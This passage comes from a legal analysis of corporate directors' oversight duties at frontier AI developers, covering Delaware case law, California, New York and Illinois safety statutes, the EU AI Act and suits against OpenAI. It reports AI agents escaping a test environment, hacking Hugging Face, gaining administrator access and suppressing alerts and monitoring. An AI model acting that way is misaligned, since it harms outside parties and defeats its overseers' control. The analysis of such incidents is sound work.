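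An officer's messages can also provide evidence of knowledge that is missing from board minutes. In the Teligent case, the court dismissed the red-flag claim against the directors but allowed such claims against two officers because of internal communications, according to Sidley (2026). But in the 2021 Boeing ruling, Zurn dismissed the claims against the officers and kept most of those against the directors, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*.

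### Business risk without bad faith

A company can suffer heavy losses without any director breaching the oversight duty. Citigroup lost billions of dollars on securities tied to risky American mortgages, and its stockholders claimed the directors had ignored plain signs of trouble, including falling house prices and the collapse of mortgage lenders. In *In re Citigroup* (2009), Chancellor William Chandler dismissed the oversight claims because the signs showed that the market was getting worse, not that anyone at Citigroup was breaking the law. Directors have to judge how much business risk to take, and the business judgment rule forbids courts from punishing them for misjudging it.

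The SolarWinds case is closer to AI because it concerned the security of software. In 2020 hackers compromised the company's update mechanism and used it to enter the networks of thousands of customers, including federal agencies. The full board had allegedly not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years, but two committees were responsible for it and one had received a briefing. The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim in 2022 (*Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle*), and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed.

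The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* points out that the judge accepted that cybersecurity was critical to an online business. But the stockholders had not shown that the company broke any binding security law, and a committee's poor reporting did not amount to bad faith. The stockholders would have had a better case if a detailed safety statute had covered the software, as such statutes cover aircraft and ice cream.

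In a 2026 case about the investment company B. Riley Financial, the Court of Chancery said that directors' oversight duty concerns their company's internal compliance, not misconduct by third parties, even when the company has a great deal of money at stake (Sultanian (2026), in *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims*). If a criminal used an AI model to attack a hospital, a stockholder suing the developer's directors would probably need to show more than the board's failure to foresee the attack. The claim would be stronger if the board had been warned that the company's own safeguards did not work, or that the company was breaking a rule about them.

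### Why a board may not put a price on breaking the law

The business judgment rule lets directors choose only among lawful options. In April 2010 an explosion at a West Virginia mine owned by Massey Energy killed 29 miners. Stockholders alleged that the company had accepted safety violations as a normal part of producing coal. In *In re Massey Energy* (2011) Leo Strine, then a judge of the Court of Chancery, wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". He declined to block the company's merger but thought the stockholders had a serious claim against Massey's leaders.

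Delaware lets people form corporations only for lawful business. A director who knowingly causes the company to break the law for profit is therefore disloyal to it. She cannot defend herself by showing that the expected fine was smaller than the expected gain, or that every competitor was breaking the law too.

The rule applies to knowing violations, and lawyers often disagree about what a law requires. Illumina, a biotechnology company, bought a cancer-detection business even though European regulators had ordered it to wait and an American regulator was challenging the purchase. Stockholders sued over a European fine of about €432 million and $3.09 billion in costs. The European Court of Justice later found that the European regulators had no jurisdiction, and the regulators withdrew the fine. On 30 October 2026 the Court of Chancery dismissed the suit. The directors had taken extensive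 legal advice, believed the purchase was lawful and continued to contest the order, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Massey Claims Arising From Close Of Merger* (2026). The Court of Chancery called their decision a business judgment "in the face of uncertain regulatory risk".

An AI developer's board could make a similar argument about a new safety statute that no court has interpreted. To do so, the board would need honest legal advice that the release was lawful. Advice that the release was unlawful but that enforcement was unlikely would make its position worse.

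### The argument that a frontier developer's board is exposed

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models. Suppose one of its models causes a disaster, and a stockholder sues the directors for failing to oversee safety. Her argument would run as follows:

1. The safety of its models is critical to the company's business.
2. Positive law governs that safety.
3. The board had no system for reporting on it, or ignored red flags.
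4. The directors knew that they were failing in their duty.

*The Ungovernable Machine* makes the fullest argument of this kind, about recursive self-improvement. It uses the term for AI systems that make lasting changes to how they improve themselves, get better at making such changes, and do so with little human approval. It argues that boards using such systems already risk liability under Delaware's oversight duty, though it acknowledges that no court has yet held the systems' safety to be critical as food safety was at Blue Bell.

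The premise about importance is still fairly strong, because a company that sells little except access to its models could lose most of its business if customers or governments stopped trusting those models. Stanford Law School notes that *Marchand v. Barnhill* involved immediate physical danger and an established regulator, and that Delaware courts have not automatically treated software the same way. But the judge in the SolarWinds case was willing to call software security critical, so the stockholder probably would not lose on this point.

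Alphabet and Meta could argue that they have many other products, but a similar argument failed for AmerisourceBergen, a large, diversified drug distributor. One of its subsidiaries illegally repackaged cancer drugs, and its board allegedly ignored years of warnings. In *Teamsters v. Chou* (2020), the Court of Chancery let the claim go ahead even though the subsidiary was only one part of the business. The Stanford essay adds that a self-improving system could be behind many of a company's products, so one failure would spread to all of them.

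Whether positive law governs the safety of a model depends on the company and the type of failure. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report some risks. The essay advises a company's lawyers to present safety to the board as a legal obligation, because directors who treat it as business risk will be in much the same position as SolarWinds' board. That is sensible advice, but calling a voluntary standard a legal obligation does not make it one. Guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, may help a judge decide whether a monitoring system is reasonable, but a company that ignores it has broken no law. The same is true of a developer's own safety framework unless a statute requires the company to follow it.

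Some scholars think the claim could work without a statute. The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics notes that the SolarWinds judge left room for liability over business risk in an "extreme hypothetical", and suggests that some uses of AI might qualify. A model that could help kill very large numbers of people would be among the most extreme business risks. Still, the judge did not apply the exception in SolarWinds, and a stockholder would be asking the court to do something new.

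The large developers' boards are better placed on reporting than Blue Bell's was. OpenAI and Anthropic both have board committees on safety, so a judge would probably quickly dismiss a claim that either board "utterly failed" to set up any system. Gaps in reporting are more likely to involve models that the company uses internally. If a self-improving system overwrites the records of its own changes, managers may have nothing reliable to send to the board. According to the Stanford essay, directors should insist on logs and human approval before they allow the use of such a system.

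A red-flag claim is more plausible, because a frontier developer's directors receive alarming information fairly often. After an incident such as the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, a board could hardly say that escape from a test was only a theoretical danger. The claim would depend on what the directors did next. A board that ordered an investigation and followed its progress would resemble Boeing's board in the 2026 case, even if a different safeguard then failed.

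The argument is weakest on knowledge. The Stanford essay tries to infer that directors knew from the fact that monitoring a self-improving system is expensive, so a company without adequate monitoring has deliberately chosen to save money. That may well be true of the managers who set the budget, but it does not show that the directors understood what the company had given up or knew that the remaining controls were too weak to satisfy their duty. Courts also let boards decide how much to spend on monitoring, provided that some reasonable system exists.

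The essay accepts that a failure of governance is not enough by itself to prove bad faith. It says that bad faith becomes provable when someone specifically warns the directors that a design choice will make the system impossible to monitor, and they go ahead without requiring adequate reports. Boards gain only a limited advantage from avoiding such warnings, because a no-system claim covers directors who know that they need safety reports and choose not to ask for any. A developer's public statements would help the stockholder prove that knowledge. If the company had been warning for years that AI might cause a catastrophe, a director would find it hard to claim that she did not realise safety needed her attention.

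### The safety team's request for eight weeks

Suppose first that the hypothetical developer's directors never see the safety team's request. The company has no safety committee or regular safety report, and the chief executive tells the board about testing when he thinks it necessary. The directors approve the early date, and the model later causes serious harm because of a fault that the missing tests would have found.

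The directors cannot defeat a no-system claim merely by saying that nobody told them, because their arrangements, like Teligent's, left the chief executive free to tell them nothing. If a statute governed the missing tests, and the directors knew that model safety was central to the company, the stockholder would have a good chance of surviving a motion to dismiss. Without such a statute, the company's lawyers would cite SolarWinds and might well win.

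Suppose instead that the board does have a committee, which meets every month and hears directly from the head of safety. The chief executive removes the request from the committee's papers and tells the head of safety not to mention it, and the directors notice nothing unusual. The directors would almost certainly escape liability for oversight, because they made a real effort to be informed and no red flag reached them. The chief executive, however, deliberately kept a serious warning from the board, which could breach both his own oversight duty and his duty of loyalty. The head of safety might also be liable if he was an officer and knew that the release was unlawful.

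The directors would be in a weaker position if the board papers had always included a safety report and this month's did not. A missing report does not prove lawbreaking, but if directors noticed the gap and decided not to ask about it, a stockholder could use that as evidence that they preferred not to know.

If the request reaches the board, its wording matters. If the safety team writes that it has found no specific danger but would be more confident after further tests, that is probably a yellow flag. The directors should still discuss it under their duty of care, but a decision to release would not be bad faith simply because the tests might have found something. Their position would be stronger if they limited the first release to a small group of customers, or asked for weekly results and kept the power to withdraw the model.

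The team might instead write that a safeguard against biological misuse has failed its test, and that the law forbids a release until it passes. If the directors approve the release without asking anyone about this red flag, a stockholder can allege that they consciously ignored it. If their lawyers honestly advise them that the safety team has misread the statute, they have a defence like that of Illumina's directors, although they would still need to act on the safeguard failure they knew about.

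Finally, suppose the lawyers agree with the safety team. Waiting would cost the company $1 billion in lost sales, and the fine for an early release would be $10 million. A director who votes to release because the fine is cheaper knowingly causes the company to break the law. She would be disloyal under the rule in *In re Massey Energy*, even if the model harmed nobody and the company came out $990 million ahead.

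## Safety laws a board must see obeyed, and who enforces them

An oversight claim is strongest when the company has broken a binding law, so directors who approve a release need to know which laws apply to it. Few laws apply. The Trump administration has so far declined to regulate AI on a large scale, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The main rules come from California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. They mostly require a developer to assess its models' risks, follow safety rules it writes itself and tell the truth about both. None requires a regulator to approve a model before its release.

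| Law and start date | Who is covered | Before or at release | After release | Maximum penalty | Role of the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California: 1 January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; fuller duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model's catastrophic risks | Report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | Receives whistleblowers' disclosures every quarter |
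| RAISE Act, New York: 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California; also file a disclosure statement with the state | Report critical incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None |
| SB 315, Illinois: 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | As in California | As in New York | Report critical incidents within 72 hours; pay for a yearly outside audit | As in New York | Receives whistleblowers' disclosures every quarter |
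| AI Act, European Union: 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; fuller duties usually above 10²⁵ operations | Test the model; assess and reduce systemic risks | Report serious incidents without undue delay | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in the Act; the code of practice expects oversight at board level |

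### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), addresses catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

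OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX all earn far more than $500 million a year, so SB 53's fuller duties apply to any of them that trains a large enough model. That company must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively internally. SB 53 sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be and no minimum time for testing. A company could publish a summary reporting serious risks and release the model the same day, if its framework allowed the release and the summary was accurate.

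The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow too. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If a model broke into another company's servers and hurt nobody, its developer might not have to report the break-in under this law.

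The one specific role SB 53 gives directors is to receive whistleblower reports. A large developer must give its safety staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers and breaches of the statute. At least once a quarter, the company must share those reports, and what it did about them, with its officers and directors, except any director whom a report accuses. The statute does not require the board to approve the framework or a release.

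That provision could matter a great deal in a Delaware court, where stockholders usually struggle to prove that a warning reached the board. If an employee has used the channel and the company has obeyed the law, there will be a dated record of the directors receiving the warning. A company that keeps the report from its directors breaks the law, but that helps a stockholder less against directors who didn't know about the report.

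### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally tougher. The legislature amended it to follow California's law more closely and cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the official code (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026).

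The amended text of the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is still stricter than California's law in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they know enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement that identifies its major owners and its contacts for officials. An office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can add reporting requirements. The Act gives directors no duties, but like SB 53, it legally requires a company to comply with its own framework.

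Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It is the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must report on whether the company has substantially complied with the Act and on the company's internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. An earlier version of the bill, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, barred the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer and barred the developer from making payment depend on the result. The quarterly reports to directors in the table also come from that version.

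The audit could affect directors more than the penalties do. Managers can describe a failed safeguard to the board as a technical problem they are already dealing with. After the 2026 Boeing ruling, a judge may well treat such a report as a yellow flag. An independent auditor's written finding that the company is breaking a safety law is much closer to a red flag, and directors could hardly deny knowing about it once the company had published it. But the first audits are not due until 2028, so they will not help a board that votes before then.

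Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' laws a de facto national standard, because developers release advanced models across the country. That standard could be fragile. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed its law despite strong opposition from the Trump administration, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

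The EU's AI Act (2024) covers companies that place a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever they are based. It presumes that a model is capable enough to create systemic risk (roughly, large-scale harm to the public) if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

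The EU penalties are much larger than those in the American laws. The hypothetical developer, with revenue of $65 billion a year, takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The largest EU fine it could face is $1.95 billion, or eleven days' revenue. The European Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, while the three state laws rely mainly on civil penalties.

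A code of practice published in July 2025 gives companies one way to show that they comply with the Act. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories of the safety chapter agree to go ahead with a model only if they have determined, by criteria they set themselves, that its systemic risks are acceptable. They also agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model and to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, which the code suggests giving to a board committee or another suitable independent body.

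A signatory that departs from the code must show the Commission that it has met its legal duties in some other way, but the departure does not in itself break the Act. Ignoring the code would therefore be less serious for its directors than ignoring Article 55 itself. They would be wise to ask the company's lawyers which of the two a proposed release would breach.

### When a safety framework becomes binding

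A developer's safety framework starts as a voluntary policy and becomes positive law when a statute requires the company to follow it. California's SB 53 has required this of large developers since January 2026, and New York will do the same in 2027 and Illinois in 2028. A director who knowingly approves a release that breaks such a framework is approving a violation of state law, which bears on whether the director acted in good faith.

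The framework's wording therefore matters a great deal. Directors can tell whether a release would comply if the framework bars release until a particular test is complete, but almost any release could comply if it promises only "appropriate" testing. Making frameworks binding may thus encourage companies to promise less. But a framework must cover the subjects the statute lists, and a very vague one would give the attorney general reason to question whether it "describes" the company's approach at all.

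A company can also put its more ambitious promises in another document. When Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025, it kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy. Directors need to know which commitments are in which document, because only the compliance framework has the force of law.

SB 53 does not prevent a company from changing its framework shortly before a release. The company must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. A board could approve a weaker framework on Monday, and the company could release a model under it on Tuesday and publish the change and the reasons for it four weeks later.

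Voluntary promises can still have legal effects. A company may put them into a contract or an agreement with a regulator. For example, OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico. A company may also be deceiving its customers if it publicly claims to follow a policy when it does not, which is one of California's main allegations against OpenAI.

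### The White House accord

The agreement that asks most of boards is not law. On 29 September 2026 President Trump unveiled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document signed by executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies agreed to four layers of safeguards:

- technical controls on their models;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
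- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the controls and receives reports from both sets of reviewers.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord also makes the board committee responsible for making sure the company fixes any problems. No state law gives directors that job. But the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model, and nobody can enforce it in court. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called it "morally binding". The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

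Ignoring the accord would break no law, so a stockholder could not base a *Massey* claim on it. If the board carried out the accord, it would have a strong defence to a claim that it had no reporting system, but it would also learn much more about the company's failures and have to respond to them.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable unreleased model in an environment meant to be isolated. The models found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production database, according to City & State PA (2026). Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. It later called the attack a "warning shot" and promised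 more isolated test environments and tighter controls on its agents, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

In August a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer protection and data privacy statutes. Pennsylvania's attorney general, a member of the coalition, argued that releasing powerful systems without enough safeguards could have consequences far beyond the companies that build them (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The attorneys general have the power to sue, and if their warning reached OpenAI's directors, the directors would find it hard to argue later that they saw the incident as purely technical.

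### California's suit against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He makes two claims in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models and that it let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms or endangers a whole community. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the damage unsafe testing could do to companies, government bodies and people online outweighs its benefit to society.

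Bonta alleges, among other things, that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and made misleading statements about its safeguards. These allegations resemble violations of SB 53, but the complaint's first page cites two older laws instead. Those laws may suit him better because they do not require him to prove a risk to more than 50 people, or to show that the policies OpenAI allegedly ignored were part of its official framework.

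The allegations about missed warnings matter most for directors. The complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other people's computers. OpenAI allegedly learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Bonta also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI, and that the company has admitted to his office losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to an account of the complaint in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô, *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*. International Business Times UK notes that the 80 are cases the company itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

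Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by withholding details of the incidents. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and had published technical and independent reports. He also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. That may be true, and a judge could consider industry practice when deciding whether OpenAI behaved unreasonably, but industry practice would not excuse misleading the public.

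California is seeking a court order that would make OpenAI introduce monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). It also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay up to $2,500 per violation. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be up to $200,000 for each defendant. Misleading statements could cost far more, because California courts have sometimes counted each misleading communication as a separate violation. Johnson & Johnson owed about $302 million in 2022 under that method for its marketing of pelvic mesh.

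The complaint names no director as a defendant. Its first page lists the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and "Does 1-100", standard placeholders for defendants who may be added later. Directors could still be added, because California allows a plaintiff to replace a "Doe" with a real name if, when it sued, it did not know the facts that made that person liable. In *People v. Toomey* (1984), a California appeal court held that someone who takes part in a company's unlawful practices, or helps with them, can be personally liable under the Unfair Competition Law. A director who approved a safety statement knowing it was false might therefore be liable, though a seat on the board alone would not be enough.

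### Other suits by states and nonprofits

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, before the Hugging Face incident, alleging that the company misrepresented ChatGPT's safety and harmed children. In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Pusateri responded that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models and would resume only when it had more safeguards. If the judge grants Florida's motion, someone outside the company will have a say in decisions that management and the board now make.

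In October eight states sued OpenAI in courts across the country. They allege that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. They seek financial penalties and an order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. OpenAI has pointed to ChatGPT's built-in protections for children. The order goes well beyond the harm the states describe, and OpenAI will presumably argue that dangerous advice from a chatbot is no reason to stop research on a different kind of system. Hindustan Times names only OpenAI as a defendant in the Florida and eight-state suits, though its short report may omit others.

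On 12 November a group of nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. Their complaint, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, names companies and the OpenAI Foundation as defendants, but no directors. Much of its introduction consists of the companies' own warnings. It cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about a 25% chance of AI going "really, really badly". It also cites a statement in Anthropic's share-offering documents that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

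This suit faces more obstacles than California's. A private plaintiff can use the Unfair Competition Law only if it has lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by spending resources to counter a threat to its mission, so the nonprofits may pass it. They would then have to persuade a judge to halt an industry's main research programme. California judges can refuse to issue such an order if doing so would require them to settle complicated policy questions better left to legislators or regulators.

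As of mid-November, the date of the latest reports, no court had ruled on California's allegations or Florida's motion. Hindustan Times reported no ruling in the eight states' suits, and the nonprofits had just filed theirs. The status of these cases may have changed by December.

### What a judgment against the company would mean for directors

Under a judgment against OpenAI, the company would owe the penalties, not its directors. A finding that the company broke the law would not usually bind directors who were not parties to the case, and it would not show that they knew about the violations. AmSouth paid about $50 million over alleged money-laundering failures, but the stockholders' claim against its directors failed.

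The judgment would still make a claim against the directors easier. The company would have suffered a specific loss, and a stockholder could point to a court's finding that the company had broken positive law instead of proving the violation herself. She would then need evidence that the directors had consciously failed to act.

An injunction would probably affect the board more than the penalties would. A court order against a company also applies to the people who run it and know about the order. If a judge ordered OpenAI to use secure test environments, and a director then approved testing in an environment she knew was insecure, she could be in contempt of court. She would also have knowingly caused the company to break the law, which is disloyal under Delaware law.

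An injunction or settlement can even change how a board works. In its 2019 privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and set up an independent privacy committee of its board. Mark Zuckerberg also had to certify the company's compliance personally. A similar settlement could legally require OpenAI to have the board committee that is voluntary under the White House accord.

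### What the suits could reveal about board knowledge

California's allegations concern what "OpenAI" knew, but a claim against directors depends on which people at OpenAI knew it. If engineers noticed that agents had escaped and told nobody, the directors face little legal risk. They could face a red-flag claim if the board's Safety and Security Committee received a report of the escape in June and asked no questions.

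The suits could help answer this because each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Bonta's lawyers would probably ask for committee papers, messages between executives, and records of who learned about each of the 80 incidents and when. Without the suits, the public might never see much of this. Even the summaries of internal risks that SB 53 requires companies to send to the state are exempt from California's public records law.

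The period after July may be more revealing than the period before it, because by then the directors had read about the attack, even if nobody had warned them beforehand. Associated Press reports that in early October OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The committee's papers would show whether directors asked about monitoring in August and September, what managers told them and whether they followed up. Evidence that they kept asking would protect them, even if the answers turned out to be wrong.

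But much of this evidence may never become public. Judges can seal documents that contain trade secrets or security details, lawyers' advice is usually confidential, and a settlement could end the case before anyone testifies.

### The ten-day release under these laws

If the hypothetical developer's board votes in December 2026, only two of these four laws, SB 53 and the EU AI Act, will be in full effect. Neither requires eight more weeks of testing. Whether the early release is lawful in California depends mainly on the company's own framework.

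If the framework requires the company to test its safeguards against biological misuse before a release, and this is one of the tests the safety team has not completed, releasing on the tenth day would violate SB 53. The company could earn back the maximum penalty in eight minutes, but the directors would have knowingly approved a breach of the law, and the exculpation clause would not protect them.

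If the framework promises only appropriate testing, the directors can probably approve the release without breaking SB 53. The company must then publish its risk report by launch day, and the report must not imply that the tests are finished. If the company has signed the EU's code, it must also determine that the systemic risks are acceptable before it offers the model in Europe. The directors could postpone that decision by launching in the United States first.

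The chief executive might instead ask the board to remove the testing requirement from the framework before the launch. SB 53 appears to allow this, but the company would have to publish its justification within 30 days. The justification would have to mention the rival's launch to be honest, and the company could break the law by publishing a misleading one.

A member of the safety team who thought the release was dangerous could report it through the anonymous channel. But the company only has to pass such reports to the directors once a quarter, so they might not see hers until two months after the launch. She could also go directly to the attorney general, and SB 53 forbids the company from punishing her for doing so if she has reasonable cause to believe the danger is specific and substantial.

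## Independent judgment when founders or investors hold the power

The law expects a director to exercise independent judgment, so studying every safety report is not enough if she then votes for a release because the founder wants it. In Delaware, independent judgment requires that she have no personal stake in the decision and be free of the influence of anyone who does, and that the board not have given up its power to decide by contract.

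Delaware judges examine a director's independence mainly to decide whether the business judgment rule applies and whether a stockholder may sue on the company's behalf without the board's consent. They usually count how many directors are independent. If most of the directors who voted had no stake in the decision and no strong ties to anyone who did, the rule normally protects the decision, unless a conflicted director controlled or deceived the others.

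### A stake, or ties to someone who has one

The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers* defines a "material interest" as a benefit, including the avoidance of a loss, that stockholders in general do not share and that would reasonably be expected to impair a director's objectivity. A chief executive whose bonus depends on launching this quarter probably has such an interest, but a director who only expects her shares to rise after the launch does not, because the other stockholders gain too.

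A director with no stake can still lack independence. According to LexBlog's *Update on Director Independence* (2019), Delaware judges ask whether she decides on the "corporate merits of the subject before the board" or is beholden to someone with an interest in it. They ask this separately for each decision, so she might be independent when the board votes on a release but not when it votes on the founder's pay.

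Friendship alone is seldom enough to show that a director lacks independence. In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), a case about Martha Stewart's company, the Delaware Supreme Court required specific facts that raised a reasonable doubt about whether a director was free to use her own discretion. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Delaware Courts’ Evolving View of Director Independence* describes how judges later began to look more closely at personal ties. In 2018, a Delaware judge considered whether Oracle's directors could fairly decide on a lawsuit against Larry Ellison, the software company's founder. He said that casual friendships and minor business dealings would not matter, but he found these directors' ties to Ellison substantial.

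### The 2025 presumption for listed companies

Delaware's Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), enacted in spring 2025, makes such ties harder to prove at a listed company. If the board determines that a director meets the stock exchange's independence rules, and she is not a party to the act in question, a court must presume that she is disinterested. A stockholder can rebut the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" showing that she has a material interest, or a material relationship with someone who does. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld SB 21's provisions on conflicts of interest in February 2026, according to Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026).

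The first ruling on the presumption came in June 2026. Fidelity National Financial, a title insurer, had granted its founder and chairman, William Foley, $50 million in stock to keep him for at least three years. A stockholder argued that several directors were too close to Foley to judge a claim over the grant. Three of them sat with him on other companies' boards and held small stakes in the Vegas Golden Knights, an ice hockey team he co-owned. Vice Chancellor Lori Will held in *Ayers v. Foley* (2026) that these facts were not enough, because the stockholder had not shown that the investments gave Foley any authority over the directors, or that their fees from the other boards were important to them. She added that trivial facts do not become substantial just because there are many of them. But she let a separate claim proceed against the directors who had approved their own pay, since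 they had an obvious personal stake in that decision.

Morris James, a Delaware law firm, reports that the judge in an earlier case thought the chance to own part of a basketball team, along with other financial help, might compromise a director's independence. The facts pointing to a lack of independence were stronger in that case, so SB 21 may not fully explain why the later one came out differently.

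Will also held that the presumption applies outside the conflicted deals that the statute mainly addresses. That could matter for AI releases, because a product launch is rarely a deal between the company and one of its directors. In *New Day, New Rules*, Micheletti, Parker and Rosenello (2026), whose firm, Skadden, advises companies, welcome the change because it makes it harder to attack directors "on weak grounds". But Delaware already required stockholders to give specific facts in these cases, so a weak challenge would often have failed anyway.

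Barton's *Delaware law changes parameters for transactions* (2025) quotes a letter in which the Council of Institutional Investors objected that exchanges' independence tests generally rely on questionnaires the directors fill in themselves. A director who forgot or concealed a conflict could therefore receive the presumption. A stockholder would have to discover the conflict some other way, and SB 21 limits the company records she can demand.

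The new presumption applies only to companies listed on a national securities exchange, so OpenAI's directors must rely on the ordinary presumption of independence while the company remains private.

SB 21 also narrowed the definition of a controlling stockholder. A person who has neither a majority of the votes nor the right to choose most of the board now qualifies only if they hold at least a third of the voting power and have managerial authority over the company. In 2024 the Court of Chancery treated Elon Musk as Tesla's controller with about 22% of the stock, which would now be too small a stake. The OpenAI Foundation would probably still count as OpenAI's controller because it appoints the directors.

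### How far a board can sign its power away

Section 141(a) puts the board in charge of the company, but the board can delegate most of its powers to a committee of directors and let officers approve everyday launches. However, the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter II. Powers* makes any authority a company gives its officers subject to section 141(a), so a board that lets the chief executive decide on releases should keep the power to overrule those decisions.

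A contract with a powerful stockholder is more difficult, because the board cannot simply take back what the company has promised. When the investment bank Moelis & Company went public in 2014, it signed an agreement with its founder and chief executive, Ken Moelis. The agreement required the board to get his written consent for 18 categories of action, including borrowing money, issuing stock and paying dividends, according to Troutman Pepper's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates Common Governance Rights in Stockholder Agreement* (2024). The board also had to recommend his candidates for most of its seats, as Milbank's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rejects Validity of New Wave Stockholder Agreement Terms* explains.

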